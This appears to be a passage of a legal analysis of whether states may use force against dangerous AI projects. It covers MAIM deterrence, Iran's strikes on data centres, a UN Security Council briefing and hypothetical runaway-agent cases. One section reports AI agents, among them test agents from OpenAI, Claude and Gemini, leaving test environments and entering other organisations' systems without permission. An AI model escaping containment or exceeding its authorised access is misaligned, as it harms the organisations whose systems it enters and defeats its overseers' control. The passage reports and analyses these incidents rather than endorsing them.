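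Those rivals would be in danger whether the project succeeded or failed. A state that kept control of its superintelligence might learn to find missile submarines or shoot down incoming missiles, leaving other countries unable to rely on their nuclear weapons for protection. If it lost control, the system might threaten everyone, including the people who built it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no major power would do nothing in the face of these risks.

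Hendrycks and colleagues also think a rival could act fairly easily. The biggest AI projects need enormous data centres, and nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles. An underground one might take three to five times as long to build, and spies and hackers could still get at it. A rival could begin with espionage, then move on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres or their power plants, though they consider physical strikes "likely unnecessary". Governments that expect to lose a large AI project before it is finished have less reason to start one, which may lead to a stalemate that postpones superintelligence.

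### Prediction, recommendation and law

All of this is a prediction, but Hendrycks and colleagues say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make the standoff safer, they recommend that governments tell one another in advance which projects would provoke which response, and prepare cyberattacks so that they do not have to use missiles. They also recommend that governments put large data centres far from cities and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Finally, they want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

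In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities. They compare themselves to analysts who described nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. This is reasonable, but a government that took their advice would still have to prepare such attacks and let its rivals know it was ready to carry them out, and Article 2(4) bans threats of force as well as its use. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, partly because they expect states to break any treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force. That brings them closer to Yudkowsky, although he proposes the use of force and they predict it.

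Their chapter on deterrence does not discuss the UN Charter or self-defence, and it mentions arms control treaties only as models of cooperation. Its main example of covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme. No government has publicly admitted to using Stuxnet, so nobody has had to defend it as lawful. If states sabotage one another's AI projects in the same way, they will create very little evidence of *opinio juris*.

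Hendrycks came closer to a legal argument six months later. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, had objected that a threat to sabotage a rival's AI development is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that other states can regard its project as an act of war. They say the threat of sabotage could be proportionate, and that powerful states would see a rival's sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence.

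These are the words of the law on self-defence, but Hendrycks and Khoja do not connect them to its rules. The Charter does not use the term "act of war", and they do not explain how building a computer system could be an armed attack. A state that acted on their argument would be engaging in preventive self-defence, because it would be responding to what a rival might do with an unfinished system. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, and they wrote three months after the strikes of June 2025.

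Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms will adapt. They point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930, yet governments later organised their defence around it. They expect officials to become more tolerant of sabotage "in the name of self-preservation" as they come to understand superintelligence. The nuclear example shows that strategic thinking can change a great deal in a few decades, but it is a weak guide to whether states would accept sabotage. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, and accepting it did not commit governments to accepting a right to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM does not depend on retaliation and would stop a project before any attack.

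### Could it work?

Most published criticism of MAIM concerns whether it would work. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and a government could keep advancing in steps that each seem too small to justify a response. Outsiders may also misjudge what a system can do, especially if its developer hides the work or spreads it across many sites. They add that most people currently regard training an AI system as legitimate business and firing missiles at a data centre as unthinkable, a view that governments would have to reverse for MAIM to work.

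MIRI sees another problem with the red line, the point at which a state would act. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as one such line, but by then a rival might have very little time left to act, and a system that writes ordinary software might also be able to do the research. MIRI also finds the argument for inspections circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

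Sabotage might also only slow a project down. Developers save their work and can return to an earlier version, and even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In simulations that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides carried on. MIRI's analyst had not yet seen even physical strikes halt development in these games, though the sample was small. If delay is not enough, a state would have to threaten targets unconnected with AI, which would increase the danger of a wider war. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A government that believed this might prefer to let its rival's project go ahead.

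Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence. States would fear sudden breakthroughs and act on poor intelligence whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, and talks about escalation could reduce the confusion. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. The United States has never specified how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit.

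This is a good answer to the claim that vague threats never deter. It does not address the difficulty of seeing what a rival is doing, since Hendrycks and Khoja rely on inspections that do not yet exist and on spying in the meantime. Vagueness also creates a legal problem, because a government that deliberately keeps its red line ambiguous gives other states no definite claim to accept.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can count chips and see buildings more easily than they can measure a program's abilities. But a state that used force at that stage would have a weaker claim of self-defence, because it would be acting even longer before any possible attack and against facilities that might have many ordinary uses.

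Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, tries to estimate how likely the prediction is to come true, assuming that the United States leads in AI and that China is the state that feels threatened. He breaks the argument into three claims:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
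| If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these together gives a chance of about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and the second claim covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, so 25 per cent is not the probability of an airstrike on a data centre. Delaney also treats whether MAIM is desirable as a separate question. Someone who thinks safe superintelligence is nearly impossible without a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who fears nuclear war more will not.

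### Iran's strikes on data centres

Iran has since attacked commercial data centres, though for a different reason. In early March 2026, days after Israel and the United States attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Buzatu (2026) reports in *Bombing Clouds* that the strikes caused fires and power cuts and disrupted banking, payments, transport and food delivery in both countries.

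According to Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026), Iran published a list of technology targets that included facilities of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and argued that they were legitimate because they served as "functional extensions of adversarial power". US forces had reportedly used AI to help select about 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. Iran was objecting to the help that computers gave an enemy it was already fighting, rather than trying to stop a dangerous AI project. A government could make the same objection to a fuel depot or a telephone exchange.

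Buzatu therefore analyses the strikes under the law of armed conflict. Under that law, a data centre may become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. The attacker must also check the facts beforehand and limit harm to civilians. Buzatu finds no public evidence that the Amazon sites were doing military work. She does not consider whether Iran was entitled to use force in Bahrain or the Emirates at all. Resolution 2817 dealt with Iran's attacks on the Gulf states in general.

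The strikes support one part of the MAIM argument, because they show how exposed large data centres are. They also show how many ordinary services may fail when one is hit, a problem that moving data centres away from cities would not solve. They do not show how governments would judge an attack on a project they considered a danger to everyone.

### AI agents in other people's systems

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) repeatedly entered computer systems without permission. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing left their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Homeland Security News Wire's *The ‘War Games’ Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of four companies and Google's Gemini entered those of three during cybersecurity experiments.

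On 23 September Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June. The agent had opened public and non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

In the press accounts of that day, neither Albanese nor any member of the Security Council called these incidents an armed attack or a use of force. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that "we were attacked by AI", but companies call almost any hostile entry into a network an attack, and "armed attack" in Article 51 is a much narrower term. A government might still have reached a legal view in private or during an investigation.

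There were good reasons not to use the language of war. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* treats the Hugging Face case as an accident, because OpenAI had tried to contain its agents and never intended them to attack anyone. The developers were private American companies, and Australia is a close ally of the United States. The Homeland Security News Wire article, by a scholar of technology law, objects even to the phrase "going rogue", because it makes the agents sound beyond their makers' control. On this view, the companies failed to set proper limits on their software and should be made to set them. Citing Axios, the article says the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

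Donald Trump took a similar approach when he addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as saying that the United States would encourage AI and "watch it closely through the Department of Justice". That department prosecutes crimes, so he was describing oversight of AI as law enforcement.

Deliberate attacks with AI are different because somebody has chosen the target. Just Security lists several, including an espionage operation that Anthropic attributed to a group linked to China, the theft of data from Mexican government agencies, and an attack on Taiwan that officials described as the first of its kind. A government could try to hold another state responsible for such attacks, though stealing information is hardly comparable to the violence that led to earlier claims of self-defence.

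In a memorandum of summer 2026, Trump ordered a programme that lets private companies, under federal control, carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The memorandum bars operations likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to reach the legal threshold of a use of force or an armed attack. The administration evidently thinks that much hostile activity online can stay below that threshold. Just Security warns that staying below it is hard to guarantee, particularly if companies lose control of AI agents they use, and that a failure could lead to a military confrontation.

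No deaths have been reported in the incidents involving test agents, and no foreign government had sent the agents. The mild official reaction is therefore poor evidence of what a government would say if an agent shut down a hospital, or if a hostile state had released one.

### The Security Council briefing

On 23 September 2026 the heads of three AI companies briefed the Security Council at a meeting that France convened. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and named misuse and loss of control as the two main dangers. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI laboratories should not make the most important decisions alone. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, who was more sceptical of the alarm, said that stories based on fear were a poor guide to decisions about AI, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On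 AI Concerns* (2026). He worried more about powerful AI in the hands of only a few companies and countries.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, used the strongest language, calling the dangers "real and imminent" and speaking of "an unprecedented threat" that no member could contain alone. Both phrases recall earlier arguments for force, the first from the law on anticipatory self-defence and the second from resolution 2249. But Bengio spoke as a scientist, not for a government. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that he wanted governments to cooperate and told them not to accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race.

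No speaker is reported to have asked for a right to use force. Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing AI models, and international reporting of serious incidents. Delangue also wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing such incidents.

The governments disagreed mainly about regulation. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, called for an international framework, and that Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, asked for stronger rules, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected a "global regulatory scheme" and said countries should build their own expertise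 and share what works. A day earlier, Trump had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

The Council first discussed AI in 2023, when China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse". The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, a summary of a debate in September 2025, reports that speakers described the misuse of AI as a possible existential threat. Strong words about AI were therefore not new in 2026, and governments had not previously treated them as a reason to claim a right of self-defence. By September that year, AI agents had since broken into other people's systems. Even so, the practical step that China and the United States were discussing that week was a way to notify each other of serious AI incidents.

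Commentators have since begun to address the legal question. In October 2026, *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, a post on the AI and citizenship law blog Future of Citizenship, discussed what international law says about using force to stop rogue AI. Official statements on that question are much harder to find. If a government believes that self-defence would cover an attack on a dangerous AI project, it has good reason to keep quiet, because its rivals could use the same argument to justify attacking its own data centres.

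## Would an AI emergency change the law as quickly as September 2001 did?

No government appears to have publicly claimed a right to use force against an AI project because it considers the project dangerous. The best starting point for judging how other states would receive such a claim is the American claim of self-defence in 2001, which they accepted within weeks. No published study appears to make this comparison in full. Kgomosotho (2025), in *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles*, comes closest, but compares only the new terms that governments adopted after 9/11 with those now spreading in debates on military AI.

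### Six conditions

When the United States went to war in the autumn of 2001, it had already suffered a grave attack and identified the attacker. It made one fairly specific legal claim, about al-Qaeda and the regime that sheltered it. The Security Council had affirmed the right of self-defence within a day of the attack. The Taliban had almost no allies, and hardly any government challenged the legality of the war.

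This list is an original analysis of the record, not a legal test that courts or scholars use. One episode can't show which conditions were necessary. The conditions also overlap, because governments protest less when the target has no friends, and a lack of protest is part of acceptance. But earlier and later events fit the list fairly well. The 2014 strikes on Islamic State in Syria followed real attacks by a known group, but they lacked a shared legal claim and Council support for self-defence, and governments still dispute them. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor failed even the first condition, and the Council condemned it.

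### Three invented cases

Suppose AI agents run by a company in state A spread beyond the company's network and disable hospitals and power stations in state B. Two thousand people die. The agents are still running, and A's government does not make the company stop them.

Suppose instead that a laboratory in state A is training what state B's government believes will be a superintelligence. The project has harmed nobody. B fears that A will use the system to dominate B, or will lose control of the system.

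Finally, suppose that B has the same fear and acts on it in secret. Its intelligence service uses a cyberattack to wreck the cooling system of A's data centre, which destroys many of the computers. B never admits to the attack.

| What was true in 2001 | Runaway agents | Feared training run | Secret sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attack had happened | The deaths are grave enough, but lawyers would dispute whether an accident is an armed attack | No | No |
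| The victim knew the attacker | B may trace the agents to the company, which did not mean to attack anyone | There is a project but no attacker | There is a project but no attacker |
| There was one determinate claim | Possible, though B could choose among several | Possible, but only as preventive self-defence | B makes no claim |
| The Council gave prompt support | Only if no permanent member protects A | Very unlikely | B does not seek any |
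| The target had few friends | Depends on A | Depends on A | Depends on A |
| Few states protested | Depends on A and on what B does | Unlikely | Possible, but the silence would have no legal meaning |

### Can an accident be an armed attack?

The case of the runaway agents is the closest to the events of 2001, but al-Qaeda meant to kill people and the company did not. Most writers on the subject think a state breaches the ban on force only if it intends to use force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, argues that neither intention nor negligence is necessary, and that a state is responsible for the forcible effects of its conduct.

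One of Buchan's precedents is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia. The pilots were using an outdated map. China told the Security Council that the bombing broke international law "whether deliberate or not". This supports Buchan less than he suggests, because China complained of violations of its sovereignty and of the treaties that protect diplomats, and did not cite the ban on force. Recent statements on cyber operations support him more. Australia and New Zealand take account of effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union refers to "expected" effects. According to Buchan, no state has yet said in such a statement that force must be intentional or negligent.

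A state is responsible only for harm that would not have happened without its conduct and that a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen. A state whose surveillance drone crashes in a neighbouring country during a storm is responsible if the storm was forecast, but not if it was a freak event. Buchan thinks that a state which deploys an AI system without adequate testing can foresee almost anything the system does. He would hold the state responsible even if the system developed an ability to attack that nobody had given it. When he wrote, he believed that technology had not reached that stage, but AI agents have since broken into outside companies' systems during tests.

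If A's army had released the agents, A might therefore have used force against B without meaning to. But Buchan is writing about systems that states deploy, and he treats attribution as a separate question that comes before causation. An army's or intelligence agency's conduct counts as the state's own, even when it exceeds orders, but a private company's normally does not. A may breach a duty to B by failing to stop the company, but that failure does not turn the company's accident into a use of force by A.

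A state can use force without committing an armed attack. Two thousand deaths would be grave enough, but some governments also consider intention. Tsagourias (2023), in *Digitalization and its Systemic Impact on the Use of Force Regime*, notes that France requires a "deliberate, offensive and malicious action" before a cyberattack can justify self-defence. He doubts that anyone could prove this once people have delegated decisions to software. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential expert study of the law on cyber operations, takes a broader approach. According to Buchan, it counts all reasonably foreseeable effects towards the threshold of an armed attack.

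The French position seems closer to how governments have treated accidents. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant spread radiation across much of Europe, and no government called it a Soviet attack. Buchan himself understands armed force as the use of a weapon, and a commercial agent that a company built to write software is not obviously a weapon. B would have a better case if the company had designed its agents to break into computers, and better still if it had seen them killing people and left them running, because the harm would then no longer be an accident.

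B would also have to prove where the agents came from. Tsagourias points out that attackers can hide or fake their identity online, so investigators may need secret intelligence as well as technical evidence to find out who was responsible. In 2001 the United States showed its allies evidence against al-Qaeda within three weeks. An investigation of software that copies itself between countries might take longer, and a government might not want to reveal how it got its evidence.

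B might try to treat the agents themselves as the attacker, but international law does not recognise them as legal persons. Tsagourias sees no obstacle in principle to recognising them, since states and international organisations are artificial persons too. If governments did so, B could describe the agents as a non-state actor, and the company's intentions would matter less. Nothing suggests that governments plan to do this, though the companies would have an obvious reason to want it, because it might let them pass the blame to their software.

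### Could a country that hosts an AI developer be "unwilling or unable"?

If B cannot attribute the deaths to A, its best argument is the "unwilling or unable" test. The test's wording could cover a company, which is a non-state actor, but governments have applied it to armed groups. Before it could extend to a developer, other states would have to accept that a company can commit an armed attack without meaning to.

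The response of A, the host state, to B's demands would matter most. A country with a leading AI company usually has a working government, which could send police to the data centre or cut off its power. If A refuses while people are dying, B can make a claim close to the narrow one of 2001, when the Taliban had also refused to act. B would not need to argue that A was unable to act, and many states that reject the "unwilling or unable" test might still sympathise.

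If A tries to stop the agents and fails, B has a much weaker case for using force. The agents may have copied themselves to rented computers in a dozen countries. Each of those countries would then be as "unable" as A, and B might be hosting copies itself. Bombing A's data centre would not stop the other copies, so B would struggle to show that the bombing was necessary. If the agents have already stopped running, B would be punishing A for an attack that was over, which is an armed reprisal.

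*Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, a 2023 article by Terranova, then a law student, examines how AI might affect the "unwilling or unable" test. It covers armed groups that use AI weapons, but not developers that lose control of a system. In its main example, a terrorist group in one of the world's poorest countries sends a swarm of semi-autonomous drones to attack crowds in a rich one. Terranova expects defences against such weapons to cost far more than the weapons do, so the poor country would be "unable" to stop the group. The test would then expose that country to foreign force, however willing it was to help.

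Her evidence that armed groups will adopt such weapons is suggestive but incomplete. She cites a count of 440 attacks in which non-state actors used armed drones, nearly all between August 2016 and March 2020, but concedes that those drones were at most semi-autonomous. Her legal point does not depend on the forecast. She observes that the victim state may be no better than the host state at stopping an AI weapon, and that the test does not require the victim state to show that it is better.

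Terranova would remove the word "unable". Under her proposal, a victim state would have to offer help first, and could use force only if the host state refused both to act and to accept that help. If states kept the word, she would want the victim to explain in its Article 51 letter why it was better able to deal with the threat than the host.

Both proposals would work well for runaway agents. A controls the company's machines and B can see what the agents are doing in its own networks, so the two governments have good reason to cooperate. B would also have to explain how missiles would stop software. But the first proposal has a gap. Terranova would let the victim go further without the host's consent if the victim decided that the host had not accepted enough help. This returns the final decision to the state that wants to use force, which is what critics already dislike about the test.

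### A training run that has harmed nobody

B cannot use the test against the feared training run, because nobody in A has attacked B or is about to. B would be claiming preventive self-defence, which the Council rejected in the case of Osirak and states have not accepted since. In Buchan's view, a state that plants software capable of an attack in another country's networks has not yet used force, though it may have made an unlawful threat. A laboratory that trains a system on its own computers has done much less, so B is far from having an ordinary claim of self-defence.

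His theory could help B in one respect, although he does not make this argument himself. If B fears that A will lose control of the system, B expects an accident, and on the traditional view an accident is not a use of force that B could defend against. If foreseeable accidents count as force, B could invoke self-defence by arguing that a state laboratory was about to use force against it. B would still have to show that the accident was imminent and would amount to an armed attack, which is hard to do for a system whose abilities nobody yet knows.

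Campaigners have already drafted a legal claim of self-defence for an AI emergency. *Article XII*, a draft treaty provision on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, cites Article 51 and "longstanding precedent". It concludes that self-defence may require "pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and authorises "Protective Actions". The notes on the corresponding article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describe narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. Signatories would not obstruct one another's reasonable actions, and would review each action to prevent abuse.

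A draft treaty by private citizens is not state practice, and most precedents weigh against it. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the government most likely to face an airstrike would be one that had stayed out. States also cannot create a wider right to bomb outsiders just by agreeing to it among themselves. Kgomosotho notes that the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when it is concluded. The drafters would have to show that Article 51 already allows such force, which is the point in dispute.

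The draft does improve on most earlier claims by stating openly what it would permit and against whom. If a large and varied group of states signed it, their signatures would be better evidence of *opinio juris* than a few letters to the Security Council. But that would take years of negotiation, and B is worried about a system that A may finish in months.

### Sabotage that nobody admits

Secret sabotage may be the most likely of the three cases. Hendrycks and colleagues predict it, though they deny advocating attacks. It would also change the law the least. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, an article on sabotage in the AI race, starts from the ban on force and its exceptions, none of which would cover B.

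B might say that a cyberattack is not force. Buchan considers it clear that a cyber operation can be force if it causes physical damage, so the ruined computers weaken B's argument. A growing number of states would also count an operation that disables networks or deletes data, if its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack. Few would count purely economic damage, and Buchan would exclude minor harm of any kind. A saboteur who quietly corrupted some of the training data might therefore stay below the threshold for force and not need a right of self-defence. This gives governments another reason not to ask for a new right.

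If B does use force, it has broken the law without proposing a different rule. Other governments may suspect B, but they can't know whether it would plead self-defence, argue that the damage fell short of force, or deny involvement. Azaria's account of silence requires a clear legal claim that other states know about, but here B has made no claim and other states don't reliably know who acted.

Tsagourias thinks digital force will create this problem generally. States will mostly use it covertly, so evidence of what they did may emerge years later or never. They also avoid saying whether particular digital operations are lawful. Custom therefore lacks both of its elements, state practice and states' beliefs about the law. He adds that if a system decides by itself when an attack has begun and how to respond, and no official took the decision, it is unclear whether the response counts as state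 practice or whose belief about the law it reflects.

The sabotage may not stay secret. If A discovers it and publicly calls it an armed attack, other states would be deciding whether A may use force to defend its data centres, rather than whether its neighbours may attack them. Third countries might also complain. Buchan imagines a technician accidentally releasing a program like Stuxnet onto the wider internet. He would hold the state that planted it responsible for the damage elsewhere, because that state could have foreseen that the program might escape. Exposing the sabotage could therefore strengthen the rules against it.

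### The veto and nuclear weapons

In 2001 the United States was both the victim and a permanent member of the Security Council. Today the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so in many AI emergencies the host state would have a veto. Under the Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council acts under Chapter VII. Washington or Beijing could therefore block any authorisation of force against itself, as well as a resolution that merely affirmed the victim's right of self-defence, as resolution 1368 did.

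B would still have the right to defend itself after the veto, but it would lack the early support that in 2001 made it awkward for other governments to object later. Unlike the Taliban, the host would have its own ambassador at the UN, and Azaria says the victim of a use of force is clearly expected to react. A's objection alone could defeat an argument that the conduct of UN members had changed the meaning of Article 51, though not necessarily a claim that customary law had changed.

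The General Assembly has no veto, and Azaria thinks states could accept a new exception in a debate there. B might win such a debate over the runaway agents if it had asked A to stop them and A had refused. It would probably lose one over the feared training run, because many members oppose any wider reading of Article 51.

Nuclear weapons affect which legal claims governments make, although they do not change the rules themselves. Few governments would bomb a data centre in the United States or China, even if they thought it lawful, so there would be very little state practice to change the law. Nuclear weapons do not prevent every strike, since Iran hit a militant group in nuclear-armed Pakistan in 2024. But a government that believed its AI project was vital to its security might respond to an attack on it much more severely than Pakistan did. A fearful rival would therefore have good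 reason to choose secret sabotage or negotiation, neither of which gives other states a claim of self-defence to accept.

Over the last two decades, governments have used the "unwilling or unable" test against countries too weak to control an armed group, but the most capable AI systems are in countries that can control their companies and deter an attack. Open force is more plausible against a country hosting such a system if it has neither a Security Council veto nor nuclear weapons.

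### The case for rapid change

The law could change fastest if such a host had few allies. Suppose that A is a small state with large data centres, and that runaway agents there have killed thousands of people in a dozen countries, including the United States and China. A's government has ignored every appeal. The American and Chinese governments tell the Security Council that they are acting together in self-defence, and nobody vetoes a resolution supporting them. All six conditions of 2001 would be present, perhaps within hours instead of weeks. People would have died in more countries than in 2001, and each of those countries could claim its own right to respond.

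Fear would push other governments in the same direction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that leaders will probably support limited military action once they understand the danger. Tsagourias worries about the effects of uncertainty in the law on the use of force, but he accepts that customary law can sometimes form quite quickly. He also lists governments' anxiety about future threats among the reasons the law is uncertain.

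New vocabulary could make the change look smaller than it was. Kgomosotho recalls that after 9/11 governments adopted terms such as "expanded imminence" and "unwilling or unable", and that armed drones later brought "signature strikes" and the "global battlefield". Each term made a disputed practice look like an application of existing law. Kgomosotho warns that terms now spreading in discussions of military AI could alter legal duties in a similar way. One is "unintended engagements", Buchan's phrase for attacks that AI systems carry out without anyone ordering them, which makes a killing sound like a malfunction. "Protective Actions" is a similarly mild term for airstrikes, and governments have used such language before. According to Terranova, South Africa's foreign minister wrote to the Security Council in 1980 to justify "protective action" against guerrillas in Zambia.

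Governments have also shown less restraint since 2025. According to a Center for International Policy article, the 2026 attack on Iran was indisputably illegal, yet several American allies reacted mildly, probably in part because they feared angering Washington. That fear might not protect them from a later argument that they had consented. Azaria reports that international courts have rarely accepted good neighbourliness, domestic politics or economic interests as an explanation for a state's silence. If the United States made a clear claim about dangerous AI projects and its allies again said little, a court could treat their silence as consent.

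### How much would really change?

This is a good argument that governments could quickly accept force against an AI project, but a much weaker one that they would accept a new rule. In the scenario with the small state, thousands of people have died and the host has refused to act. The new element would be that a company had caused the deaths by accident. If other states accepted the response, they would be extending the narrow claim of 2001 to a new kind of non-state actor, not agreeing that a government may bomb a laboratory because of what it might build.

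Governments' past responses to fear support this distinction. After 9/11, frightened governments supported the war in Afghanistan, but they were uneasy about the one sentence in which the United States reserved the right to act against other organisations and states. Fear before any attack has had less effect. When speakers told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI could endanger humanity, governments discussed standards, monitoring and cooperation. There is no comparable evidence yet for the prediction that leaders will support airstrikes once they understand the danger, although an actual disaster might change their minds.

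Kgomosotho's comparison suggests that new terms spread faster than the law changes. More than twenty years after 9/11, states remain deeply divided over the terms that followed it, and many have rejected them. "Meaningful human control", a phrase about autonomous weapons, has had more careful scrutiny. It began with civil society groups and became central to the UN's discussions, where many states have adopted it and others sharply disagree. Kgomosotho regards this open argument as the right way to treat a new term. A phrase that a government introduced during an emergency would get no such scrutiny at first, so states might well repeat it in their first few letters to the Council. Objections would probably come later, as they did with "unwilling or unable".

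Weaker restraint makes a powerful state more likely to attack an AI project, whether or not the law allows it. The law is more likely to change as a result only if that state claims a right that others could use too. The United States avoided making such a claim over Iran in 2026 by stressing how exceptional Iran was. It would have even more reason to avoid one over AI, because it hosts many of the projects that a general rule would expose to attack. China has the same problem. If either country claimed that AI projects are lawful targets when they endanger other countries, the other could decide that its rival's laboratories met that test.

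If the two governments did agree on a weaker target, they could also ask the Security Council to authorise force. Authorisation would set a serious political precedent but leave the law of self-defence unchanged. They might still prefer to act without it, as the United States did in 2001, to keep control of the operation. Their claim of self-defence would then need support from many other states. Smaller states that had welcomed data centres would have good reason to object, because they would see that they were the likely targets.

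Even a rule that states accepted in a week might not last. Tsagourias warns that a custom which forms quickly may reflect only the circumstances of the moment and hinder later development. A right to strike large data centres would make sense only as long as dangerous AI needed them. If developers learned to train such systems on smaller machines in many places, the right would either become useless or justify strikes in far more countries than states had intended.

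## How could states respond to an AI emergency without widening the right to use force?

Suppose again that AI agents run by a company in state A disable hospitals in state B. Instead of bombing A's data centres, B can hold A responsible for failing to control the company, put pressure on A by other means, or ask the Security Council to impose duties on every government. None of these options requires other states to accept a new exception to the ban on force, though some would work badly if A were powerful.

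### The duty of due diligence

A state must take reasonable steps to prevent activities on its territory from causing serious harm in other countries, a duty known as *due diligence*. The leading case began in October 1946, when two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) could not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. Similarly, B would not have to attribute the agents' conduct to A, because A would be responsible for its own failure to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

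The Trail Smelter arbitration is closer to the case of an AI company, because nobody intended any harm. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada damaged crops and trees in the United States, and in 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible. In 2010 the ICJ added that a state must assess an industrial project in advance if it may cause significant harm across a border. Testing an AI agent before release is an obvious parallel.

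It is less certain how far the duty covers AI agents. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they let companies develop and deploy agents on their territory. On this view, the duty covers malfunctions as well as misuse, and protects foreign companies and individuals as well as governments. The article recommends testing before and after release, systems to detect failures, limits on what an agent can do, and human oversight of high-stakes decisions. A court might use these measures to judge whether a government had been careful enough, but no international court appears to have considered the question.

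Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them online. Estonia, France, Germany and the Netherlands treat it as law in cyberspace, while Britain and Israel have expressed doubts. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice and *opinio juris* to support a general duty. The US position is a serious obstacle because many leading AI developers are American.

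Even where the duty applies, a state must make a reasonable effort but does not have to succeed. If A supervised the company properly and the disaster happened anyway, A has broken no law and B may have nobody to hold responsible. Just Security adds that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm, and AI agents can be unpredictable. Unpredictability has become a weaker excuse since agents broke out of test environments in 2026. A government can now foresee that an agent may enter other people's systems, even if it cannot foresee which ones.

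A government also needs information to act. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main US testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has much more power over its companies but divides it among several agencies, some of which lack technical expertise. A government's ignorance should not be a defence if reasonable care includes finding out what a dangerous industry is doing.

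### Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, Britain sent warships to sweep the mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure evidence. The ICJ held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, even though Albania had broken the law first. An injured state may take countermeasures, but they must not involve force.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make the responsible state comply with its obligations. The International Law Commission set out the conditions for countermeasures in August 2001, a month before the 9/11 attacks. The injured state must first call on the responsible state to comply. It should normally also give notice and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent measures to protect its rights without first doing either. Its response must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible,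 reversible, and must stop once the responsible state has complied.

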